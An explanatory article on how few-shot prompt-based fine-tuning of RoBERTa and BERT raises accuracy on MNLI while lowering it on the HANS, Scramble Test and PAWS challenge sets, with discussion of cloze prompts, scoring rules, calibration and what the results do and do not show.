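# How few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning brings back word-overlap heuristics in natural language inference

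## Natural language inference, the HANS test and cloze prompts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", even though every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A program that answered "yes, it follows" whenever the words matched would get this pair wrong. It would get the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" right, so testing it only on pairs like that would wrongly suggest that it could handle the passive.

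Models trained on NLI data often rely on a word-matching shortcut. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) found that a language model with no NLI training partly resisted this shortcut, and that training it on a few hundred examples per label brought the shortcut back. The result depends on the HANS test, which checks for the shortcut, and on cloze prompts, which put NLI questions to a model that has had no NLI training.

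### The task and its labels

Most experiments on this question use the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) as their training set. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced it. Crowdworkers read a premise from an existing text and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. These hypotheses were labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true (or appropriate) whenever the premise is true, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means neither holds.

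An older corpus, SNLI, used photo captions as premises, and its instructions to workers illustrated each label with an example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives "There are animals outdoors" as a true description, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

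MNLI has 392,702 training pairs from five kinds of text, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Its development and test pairs add five more kinds. Williams and colleagues had four more workers label each of these held-out pairs, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. Individual workers agreed with that answer 88.7% of the time, so the labels record, with some noise, how ordinary readers interpret a sentence rather than what can be logically proved.

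Many entailed hypotheses in such data reuse the premise's wording. In one MNLI premise, the Boston Center controller "received a third transmission from American 11", and the entailed hypothesis differs mainly in using "got" for "received". Matching words and understanding the sentences lead to the same answer for such a pair.

### Three nested heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) divides the shortcut into three heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that it entails any contiguous run of its words, and the constituent heuristic is to assume that it entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram that groups a sentence's words into phrases.

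Each of these rules gives the right answer on many pairs. A pair with overlapping words is a supporting example if the premise entails the hypothesis, and a contradicting example if it does not.

| Heuristic | Supporting example (entailment) | Contradicting example (non-entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
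| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run uses only words from the premise. All three therefore predict "entailment" when the premise is "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and the hypothesis is "The actor slept". Only the two broader heuristics apply to "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". The hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words but not a phrase in it, since "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and it is the senator who danced. Only the lexical overlap heuristic applies to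 "The lawyer visited the doctors", which reorders the words of its premise.

### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues turned these definitions into a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates that generate supporting examples and five that generate contradicting ones. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. One subsequence template has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N1 and N2 are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Although the heuristics are nested, the three parts of HANS do not overlap. For example, no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is also a subsequence or a constituent of its premise.

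Templates produce stilted sentences, but they let the designers rule out other ways of reaching the right answer. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books do not read. McCoy and colleagues therefore started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every transitive verb, and they checked their additions by hand.

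HANS also controls for verb frames, the kinds of phrase that can follow a verb. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognizing this requires knowing that "believed" can introduce a whole clause. A model that had only seen "believed" with a plain object, as in "I believed the man", could fail because it lacked that knowledge, not because it used a heuristic. The test therefore uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every relevant frame.

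HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, where MNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart on its sentence pairs. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open that the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would infer that he did not, which suggests contradiction. Testing a three-label model on HANS therefore requires a rule for converting its answers to two labels, and for untrained models the choice of rule affects the results.

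HANS is balanced, so a program that always answers "entailment" scores exactly 50%, with 100% on the half that supports the word-overlap heuristic and 0% on the half that contradicts it. Random guessing would also score about 50% overall, but with about 50% on each half, so separate scores for each half are needed to distinguish the two.

### People and models on HANS

People find HANS harder than MNLI. McCoy and colleagues had 95 crowdworkers judge a sample of the pairs. The workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% on MNLI for workers on the same platform in an earlier study. Three linguists who did not know the test averaged 97%. Psycholinguists have already documented some of the difficulty. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people wrongly conclude that Jerry played the violin.

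The crowdworker figure deserves some caution, since the researchers kept only participants who answered all ten control questions correctly and discarded 105 others. But the argument depends on how the errors were distributed. The workers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was non-entailment, whereas people who matched words would have done much better on entailment than on non-entailment.

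The models did that. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. DA aligns the words of the two sentences without any information about their order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree. The fourth was BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, which had processed billions of words of text before its NLI training.

| Model | MNLI test | HANS, supporting: lexical / subsequence / constituent | HANS, contradicting: lexical / subsequence / constituent |
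|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

BERT's six HANS scores average about 55%, which is close to chance, but the individual scores vary widely. Its 16% on lexical overlap pairs that contradict the heuristic is also an average of uneven results. It scored 39% on pairs with conjunctions ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists"), but 0% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects and 0% on passives ("The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor"). It also correctly rejected about half of the clauses introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", but none of the main clauses that depended on such a condition.

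A model that scores 84% on MNLI and 0% on passives has not learned inference as well as its MNLI score suggests, but it may still have the syntactic information it needs. McCoy and colleagues cited separate evidence that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, and thought it unlikely that a comparatively small amount of NLI training had erased that ability. They attributed the failure more to MNLI, which has few pairs on which the heuristics give the wrong answer.

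Recent papers report the same pattern. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding such shortcuts automatically, reports that the smaller version of BERT, with standard training on MNLI, reaches 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS, and only 9.5% (plus or minus 9.8 points) on contradicting lexical overlap pairs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baseline models labeled 94.7% of HANS examples "entailment", though only half are.

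### Asking a question by leaving a blank

If BERT already had the grammatical information and NLI training did not teach it to use that information, it would be useful to know how the model classified these pairs before that training. The method that McCoy and colleagues used cannot show this, because the part of the model that outputs an NLI label does not exist until training begins. Cloze prompts make it possible to test the model before NLI training.

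BERT is a masked language model, pretrained largely by predicting hidden words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In each passage they picked 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a special mask marker and 10% with random pieces, and left the other 10% unchanged. For each chosen position, the model outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. The task resembles the cloze test, the fill-in-the-blank exercise that gave cloze prompts their name.

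A cloze prompt rewrites a task so that the answer is a missing word. It needs a template, which places the input around a blank, and label words, which stand for the labels. For NLI the usual template is the premise, a question mark, a blank, a comma and the hypothesis. The label words are Yes for entailment, Maybe for neutral and No for contradiction. The idea is that in ordinary writing "Yes" tends to come before a restatement and "No" before a correction. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) developed this approach for training on small data and illustrates it with "Mia likes pie? ____, Mia hates pie."

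Utama and colleagues rewrite a HANS pair in the same way. The premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned" become:

> The managers near the scientist resigned? ____, the scientist resigned.

The model reads the whole line and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for the blank. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, left over from pretraining, and the product of the two vectors is that word's score. For classification only the scores of the label words matter. Schick and Schütze write $s(l \mid x)$ for the score of the word that stands for label $l$ given input $x$, and turn the scores into label probabilities with

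$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the labels. Say the scores for this pair came out at 1.0 for Yes, 0.5 for Maybe and 2.0 for No (invented numbers, to show the arithmetic). The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 7.39, which add up to 11.76, so the probabilities are 23% for entailment, 14% for neutral and 63% for contradiction. The prediction is contradiction, which on HANS counts as non-entailment and is correct. A model that relied on word overlap would give Yes the highest score.

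The choice of template and label words makes a large difference to accuracy. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) tested this on SNLI with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with the same kind of masked-word pretraining, trained on 16 examples per label. The template above gave 77.2% accuracy. Moving the blank to the end gave 65.8%, and putting the hypothesis before the premise gave 62.9%. Keeping the template but scrambling the label words, so that Maybe stood for entailment, No for neutral and Yes for contradiction, gave 60.6%.

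### Three ways to use a pretrained model

With a prompt, a researcher can use a pretrained model zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning or task examples. The probabilities the model assigns to Yes, Maybe and No serve as its prediction. Researchers can therefore test whether the heuristics were present before any NLI training.

Prompt-based fine-tuning uses the same prompt but also trains the model. The loss for each labelled example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. In the invented case above, the loss is 0.46 if the correct label is contradiction and 1.46 if it is entailment. Training adjusts the pretrained weights to lower that loss across the examples. It adds no new weights, since the model already has vectors for Yes, Maybe and No.

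Classifier-head fine-tuning is the older method, which Devlin and colleagues introduced for BERT and McCoy and colleagues used. The input is a special marker followed by the two sentences, and a new output layer, the classifier head, maps the model's vector for that marker to a score for each label. There is no blank and there are no label words. The new layer starts from random numbers and trains along with the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues point out that it adds 2,048 weights to RoBERTa-large for a two-label task, so the three NLI labels need 3,072, which are hard to fit from a few dozen examples.

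That is one reason why researchers with few examples came to prefer prompts. Schick and Schütze gave another, which is that a few examples may not show what the task is. If one review praises a pizza and another, with a different label, complains that you can get better sushi for half the price, it is unclear how to label a third that calls the pizza average and not worth the price. The labels might separate pizza from sushi, good from bad, or reviews that mention prices from those that do not. Anyone who knows that the task is about prices can label the third review at once. A prompt supplies some of that knowledge in words, while a new classifier head has to learn all of it from the examples.

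In early results on MNLI, Schick and Schütze's method scored well above classifier-head fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. With 50 training examples in total (not per label), it scored 63.9% and the classifier head 45.6%. With 100 the scores were 74.7% and 47.9%, and with 1,000 the gap narrowed to 85.3% against 73.1%. Some of that lead came from the extra steps in their method, which trains several prompted models, uses them to label a large pool of unlabelled text, and trains a final classifier on the result. The baseline had only the labelled examples.

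Gao and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, using one hand-written prompt and no unlabelled data. They trained on 16 examples per label (K = 16) and averaged the results over five random draws of the training data.

| RoBERTa-large on MNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 32.7% |
| Zero-shot, with prompt | 50.8% |
| Classifier-head fine-tuning, K = 16 | 45.8% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, K = 16 | 68.3% |
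| Classifier-head fine-tuning, all of MNLI | 89.8% |

With 48 examples, the classifier head did worse than the same model with a prompt and no examples, and its results varied more from draw to draw (a standard deviation of 6.4 points against 2.3). On SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning caught up at around K = 256 with the full method of Gao and colleagues, which also places a few solved examples in the input.

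All of these scores measure in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. McCoy and colleagues had already found that a model can reach 84% on this measure and still fail almost every pair where word overlap is misleading. Neither Schick and Schütze's comparison nor Gao and colleagues' includes HANS, so the jump from 50.8% to 68.3% could reflect better inference, a stronger overlap heuristic, or both.

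## RoBERTa-large trained on 0 to 512 examples per label

Utama and colleagues tested their few-shot models on both MNLI and HANS to distinguish better inference from stronger word matching. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with the usual NLI prompt on increasingly large random samples of MNLI. As the samples grew, accuracy rose on MNLI and fell on HANS.

### Samples, settings and scoring

Each sample contains K examples per label, with K doubling from 16 to 512. MNLI has three labels, so the smallest sample has 48 pairs and the largest 1,536, about 0.4% of the full training set. Because results on so few examples depend heavily on which ones are drawn, Utama and colleagues drew five samples for each K, trained a separate model on each, and compared the medians. At K = 0, the pretrained model answers through the prompt alone, without further training.

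In every run, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss after each batch of eight examples, and a learning rate of 0.00001 controls the size of the adjustment. One pass through the data takes 6 such steps at K = 16 and 192 at K = 512, so a larger sample can also mean more training steps. To separate the effects of sample size and training steps, Utama and colleagues ran another check that kept the samples fixed and varied the number of passes.

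Much of this procedure comes from Gao and colleagues, who also used five random samples. But they gave each training sample a development set of the same size and chose the settings that did best on that set. Utama and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, as Schick and Schütze had done. This may have lowered accuracy at some values of K. It probably had less effect on the HANS results, since tuning on more MNLI pairs would not have favoured models that resist the heuristics.

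Utama and colleagues score a three-label model on HANS as McCoy and colleagues do, by adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction to get the probability of non-entailment. For example, if the model assigns 45% to Yes, 30% to Maybe and 25% to No (invented numbers), its answer on MNLI is entailment, because Yes has the highest probability. On HANS, its answer is non-entailment, because Maybe and No add up to 55%.

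### MNLI accuracy rises and HANS accuracy falls

Before training, the model scores 51.1% on MNLI, close to the 50.8% that Gao and colleagues measured. Accuracy then climbs quickly and levels off towards K = 512, where it reaches 84.3%. Over the same range, HANS accuracy falls from 62.6% to 54.8%, a decline that testing only on MNLI would miss. Random guessing scores about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so the two starting points are not directly comparable.

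The average of the MNLI and HANS scores, which Utama and colleagues use as a summary, rises from 56.8% to 69.5%, because the model gains 33 points on MNLI and loses only 8 on HANS. The HANS loss looks more serious when the pairs that support the heuristics are scored separately from those that contradict them. With more training data, accuracy rises on the supporting pairs and falls on the contradicting ones, so much of the change cancels out in the overall HANS score.

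The gap is widest on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where median accuracy reaches 100% on supporting examples and drops below 10% on contradicting ones. A model with those scores answers "entailment" for more than 95% of the pairs. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on all of MNLI, it scored 95% and 16% on the same part. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, behaves much the same after training on at most 1,536 examples.

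On the subsequence and constituent parts, accuracy also goes up on supporting examples and down on contradicting ones, but the change is smaller than on lexical overlap. One reason is that the untrained model does best on the lexical overlap part, so its accuracy there has further to fall.

Some arithmetic shows that the other two parts still end up close to chance. If the lexical overlap scores above hold at K = 512, that part averages between 50% and 55%. For all of HANS to come out at 54.8%, the subsequence and constituent parts must then average roughly 55% to 57%. (This is approximate, because medians do not add up exactly.)

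### Comparisons and duplicate questions

HANS uses its own templates and a small vocabulary, so a drop in scores on HANS alone could reflect a peculiarity of that test. Utama and colleagues ran the same experiment on two more tasks, each with its own challenge set.

One task is SNLI, an NLI corpus whose premises are photo captions. Its challenge set is the Scramble Test from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). Utama and colleagues use the pairs in which both sentences are comparisons containing the same words. For example, the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails an identical hypothesis and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses overlap completely with the premise, so a model has to use word order to tell them apart.

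Word overlap is a useful cue on SNLI. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* reports that SNLI pairs with a lot of overlap are much more likely to be entailment or neutral. Training on SNLI therefore rewards a model for avoiding "contradiction" when the words match, but "contradiction" is the correct answer for half of the example above. The Scramble Test is fairly independent of HANS. McCoy and colleagues note that HANS contains no comparatives, that the vocabularies differ, and that many Scramble Test sentences are implausible, such as one comparing a "famous and arrogant cat" with a "dog with glasses in a white dress".

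The results on this task resemble those on MNLI. Accuracy on SNLI rises from 49.7% to 88.1%, while accuracy on the Scramble Test falls from 64.7% to 50.1%, almost twice the fall on HANS. But the published curves split the Scramble Test by sentence length, not by whether examples support or contradict the heuristic. If the two labels are about equally common, a model could score 50.1% by always answering "entailment" or by guessing. The fall is therefore consistent with the word-overlap explanation, but it is less direct evidence than the results on the two halves of HANS.

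The other task, Quora Question Pairs, is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The prompt puts the blank between the questions, with Yes for duplicate and No for non-duplicate. The heuristic is to assume that two questions with the same words have the same meaning. The challenge set, PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), contains pairs such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and "Who pays for Obama's campaigning for Hillary?", which are not duplicates. It also contains pairs where swapping words doesn't change the meaning, such as a question about driving rules "in Georgia versus Mississippi" and the same question with the states reversed.

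For this task Utama and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the pairs labelled duplicate that really are duplicates, with recall $R$, the share of the true duplicates that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Unlike accuracy on a balanced test, F1 has no fixed chance level. If a third of the pairs in a test were duplicates and a model labelled every pair a duplicate, its precision on duplicates would be 1/3 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 50%. Its F1 on non-duplicates would be 0%, since it would never predict that label, and the average of the two would be 25%.

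F1 on Quora Question Pairs rises from 35.4% to 82.1% with fine-tuning, and F1 on PAWS falls from 51.8% to 29.6%. Both changes are in the same direction as on the other two tasks, but the exact numbers are harder to interpret. Utama and colleagues plot F1 separately for duplicates and non-duplicates and do not state how they combine the two. Gao and colleagues report a zero-shot F1 of 49.7% on Quora Question Pairs with the same model, template and label words, although the two groups' zero-shot accuracies on MNLI and SNLI agree to within 0.3 points. The groups may therefore have calculated F1 differently.

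| Test | Zero-shot | Prompt-based fine-tuning, K = 512 | Classifier-head fine-tuning, K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 51.1% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| HANS (accuracy) | 62.6% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 49.7% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| Scramble Test (accuracy) | 64.7% | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| Quora Question Pairs (F1) | 35.4% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8% | 29.6% | 26.8% |

At K = 512, classifier-head fine-tuning does slightly worse than prompt-based fine-tuning on all six tests, including HANS, where it scores 52.6%. Using a prompt does not prevent the fall, however.

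### Other prompts

Gao and colleagues found that small changes in the prompt can change accuracy by more than 10 points, so the fall on HANS might depend on one particular template. Utama and colleagues repeated the comparison with three templates that Gao and colleagues had generated automatically.

Gao and colleagues generated templates with T5, a model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. They gave it training pairs with the correct label word between the two sentences, and it generated the text around that word. They then fine-tuned a model with each candidate template and kept the templates that did best on a small development set. A similar search can choose the label words, starting from the words to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability in the blank for each label. These searches find label words that people would be unlikely to pick by hand, such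 as "Plus" for neutral.

| Template | Label words (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | MNLI, zero-shot → K = 512 | HANS, zero-shot → K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| premise? ____, hypothesis | Yes, Maybe, No | 51.1% → 84.3% | 62.6% → 54.8% |
| premise. ____, you are right, hypothesis | Fine, Plus, Otherwise | 46.3% → 84.2% | 62.0% → 53.2% |
| premise. ____, you're right, hypothesis | There, Plus, Otherwise | 49.9% → 83.9% | 61.3% → 52.7% |
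| premise. ____! hypothesis | Meaning, Plus, Otherwise | 44.5% → 84.4% | 61.7% → 56.0% |

All four prompts start at about 62% on HANS and lose 5.7 to 8.8 points with fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned MNLI scores are within half a point of one another. The zero-shot MNLI scores differ more, and the hand-written prompt has the best one, which makes sense if the search selected the generated prompts for their accuracy after fine-tuning. The generated prompts are not strictly zero-shot, because the search that produced them used labelled examples. The hand-written prompt doesn't have this problem, and its HANS score also falls.

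### Smaller pretrained models

Utama and colleagues also compared four pretrained models. The smaller ones start nearer to 50% on HANS, so their total scores have less room to fall. A later experiment with BERT-base shows that a smaller fall does not mean they resist the heuristics better.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, used the same procedure, template and values of K. They report the mean of three runs, with separate scores for the two halves of HANS at every K.

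| K | MNLI | HANS, all | HANS, supporting | HANS, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 50.8% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 50.3% | 99.4% | 1.1% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 56.4% | 50.7% | 98.1% | 3.3% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 0.1% |

BERT's total accuracy on HANS falls by only 5.3 points between K = 0 and K = 512, because a gain on the supporting examples offsets most of its 53-point loss on the contradicting examples.

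In BERT, nearly all of the growth in reliance on surface heuristics happens by K = 32, or 96 training pairs, although Utama and colleagues describe it as gradual. By then MNLI accuracy has risen by less than 5 points. It rises by another 14.5 points between K = 32 and K = 512, while the HANS scores hardly change. So BERT learns to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap long before it makes most of its gains on MNLI.

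At K = 16, the standard deviation across the three runs is 16.5 points on supporting examples and 13.9 points on contradicting ones, so some of these models relied on the heuristic much more than others. By K = 64, the standard deviations fall to about 1 point or less.

### How much the five samples can show

Variation between runs is a concern for the RoBERTa-large results too, since each median comes from only five models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 BERT models that had similar scores on ordinary test data. Their accuracy was fairly consistent on five of the six HANS categories (supporting and contradicting examples for each of three heuristics), but it ranged from 5% to 55% on examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

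These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point range on them can shift the HANS total by about 8 points, about as much as the fall from 62.6% to 54.8%. A median of five reduces the effect of an unusual run, but a single comparison between K = 0 and K = 512 would still be weak evidence on its own. The case is much stronger because HANS accuracy falls with all four prompts, BERT shows the same shift with far less variation from K = 64 on, and scores also fall on two challenge sets with different sentences.

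### Lost ability or unused ability

Utama and colleagues concluded that few-shot fine-tuning can destroy the pretrained model's ability to ignore surface features such as word overlap. They suggested that training fits the weights too closely to a small sample with few or no counterexamples to the heuristic.

With more training examples, scores rise on ordinary test data and fall on the challenge sets. On HANS, the losses come from the examples that contradict the word-overlap heuristic. Any further claim is interpretation and depends on assumptions that the experiment does not test.

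The zero-shot score of 62.6% may not show that the model had an ability to ignore overlap. Rajaee and colleagues claim only that the bias does not come from pretraining. BERT's zero-shot scores of 57.5% and 53.1% support this, because they show no strong preference for either answer. They are also close to chance, so a model can be free of the bias without being good at the task.

The HANS scores alone don't justify the word "destroy", because HANS measures only a model's answers. A fine-tuned model that gets almost every contradicting lexical overlap pair wrong may have lost the information about who did what to whom, or it may still have that information and give it too little weight. McCoy and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation for BERT. Utama and colleagues chose the first, attributing the fall in scores to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier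 skill as it trains on new data. They therefore tried keeping the weights close to their pretrained values.

The missing-counterexamples explanation is plausible, but Utama and colleagues support it by citing earlier work, and they drew all their main training samples at random. Testing it would require varying the number of counterexamples while keeping the sample size fixed.

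## How far the untrained prompted model avoids the heuristics

The untrained model scores 62.6% on HANS, which is better than guessing, but some of its apparent resistance to the heuristics may only be a preference for answering "No" or "Maybe". The claim that fine-tuning destroys a useful ability depends on this score. Utama and colleagues call the zero-shot scores on the challenge sets high and note that the HANS score is above the model's 51.1% on MNLI, but that comparison is misleading.

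### Two chance levels

Guessing scores 50% on HANS but only about 33% on MNLI. To compare the two scores, imagine that the model knows the right answer for a share $s$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. If $c$ is the chance level, its accuracy $A$ is

$$A = s + (1 - s)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}.$$

For RoBERTa-large, $s$ is 25% on HANS and 27% on MNLI. The untrained model is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score on both tests, so its lead on HANS disappears. All three smaller models that Utama and colleagues tested have a lower $s$ on HANS than on MNLI.

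| Zero-shot model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | $s$ on MNLI | $s$ on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 51.1% | 62.6% | 27% | 25% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 58.1% | 22% | 16% |
| BERT-large | 45.3% | 55.4% | 18% | 11% |
| BERT-base | 43.5% | 55.9% | 15% | 12% |

This model is crude because it assumes that a classifier is certain about some pairs and guesses on the rest, whereas a real classifier is partly confident about many pairs. It still shows that none of these models does unusually well on HANS. RoBERTa-large scores about halfway between chance and the 76% that McCoy and colleagues measured for crowdworkers.

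### What a label preference can and cannot explain

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments. Let $a$ be the share of supporting pairs that a model labels "entailment" and $b$ the share of contradicting pairs that it labels "entailment". Its accuracy is then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

A model that ignores the sentences has $a = b$, so it scores exactly 50% whatever label it prefers.

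A score of 62.6% therefore means a gap of about 25 points between $a$ and $b$. A label preference alone cannot produce that gap, so the untrained RoBERTa-large can distinguish some entailments from non-entailments. For BERT-base, the separate scores that Rajaee and colleagues published give a gap of only about 11 points.

The total does not show how the model divides its answers, though. Suppose one model labels 30% of supporting pairs and 5% of contradicting pairs "entailment", and another labels 95% and 70%. Both score 62.5%. The first seems almost immune to word overlap because it gets 95% of the contradicting pairs right, but it also rejects most of the true entailments. The second seems badly biased because it gets 30% of the contradicting pairs right. By this measure, both tell the labels apart equally well, but they differ in how readily they answer "entailment".

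So a high score on the contradicting half is weak evidence that a model understands the sentences, and a drop in that score during fine-tuning may partly reflect a growing tendency to answer "Yes".

It is also unclear how general the 25-point gap is. HANS has only 30 templates, so a model that got eight of them entirely right and guessed on the other 22 would score 63%. A few constructions that the model happens to handle well could account for the whole result.

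### Turning three probabilities into two answers

To get a two-label answer for HANS, Utama and colleagues add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction, a rule they credit to McCoy and colleagues. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest score and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They mention adding the scores as an alternative.

The two rules can give different labels. With probabilities of 0.40 for Yes, 0.35 for Maybe and 0.25 for No, the top-label rule gives entailment and the summing rule gives non-entailment.

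The summing rule gives entailment only if Yes gets more than half of the probability, while the top-label rule can give entailment with anything over a third. The two rules disagree when Yes is the most probable label but has less than half of the total. Summing then gives non-entailment, which raises accuracy on the half of HANS that contradicts the heuristics and lowers it on the half that supports them.

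McCoy and colleagues found little difference between the rules because their trained models almost always gave more than 50% probability to a single label, in which case the rules must agree. They also tried merging neutral and contradiction before training, with similar results. Later work on trained models still uses the top label. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to score a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on MNLI.

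An untrained model has not been fine-tuned to choose confidently among these three words, so its probabilities may often be close together. If Yes never passed 0.5, the summing rule would label every pair non-entailment and score 100% on contradicting pairs and 0% on supporting ones. RoBERTa-large is not that extreme, since its total is not 50%. But its zero-shot scores are more sensitive to the rule than its scores at K = 512, so the size of the fall between them may also depend on the rule.

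A threshold-free measure, usually the area under the ROC curve (AUC), would avoid the problem. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supporting pair gets a higher score for Yes than a randomly chosen contradicting pair. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a model that always ranks supporting pairs higher.

Suppose a model gives Yes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 on three supporting pairs and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20 on three contradicting pairs. Under the summing rule it labels all six non-entailment, so its accuracy is 50%. However, the supporting pair has the higher probability in eight of the nine comparisons between the two groups, so the AUC is 0.89. The model ranks the pairs well, but its cut-off is too high.

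Utama and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on both how well the model ranks examples and where the cut-off is set. AUC measures only the ranking, so it would help settle whether fine-tuning destroys the model's ability to tell entailment from non-entailment or leaves it unused. A high AUC after fine-tuning would suggest that the model still has the ability but doesn't use it, and one near 0.5 that it has lost it.

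### Label bias and calibration

Label bias is a tendency to prefer certain answers regardless of the input. Prompted models are prone to it because they answer with ordinary words. "Yes" and "Maybe" appear with different frequencies and in different contexts in a masked language model's training data, which affects how likely the model is to predict each word in the blank. The template also matters, since some words are more likely than others between a question mark and a comma.

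Calibration is meant to remove the preference. In the method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, the researcher first gives the model the template with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the label probabilities as an estimate of the bias. The researcher then divides the label probabilities for each real input by these estimates and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that the meaningless input gives 0.60 for Yes, 0.10 for Maybe and 0.30 for No, and a HANS pair gives 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36. The uncalibrated answer is entailment under both scoring rules. Dividing gives 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, which rescale to 29%, 32% and 39%. The answer becomes contradiction, because this pair made Yes less likely than usual and No more likely. (All of these numbers are invented.)

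Calibration could raise or lower the zero-shot HANS score. RoBERTa-large scored between 61% and 63% with four prompts whose label words ranged from "Yes" to "Meaning". The model's preferences among such different words probably differ a good deal, so the stable score suggests that label bias does not explain all of it.

A prompt can also fail to convey the task. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Webson and Pavlick that models can perform very well even with misleading or irrelevant prompts. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model takes "Yes" to mean "the second sentence follows from the first", and a poor zero-shot score may mean only that the model did not understand the question.

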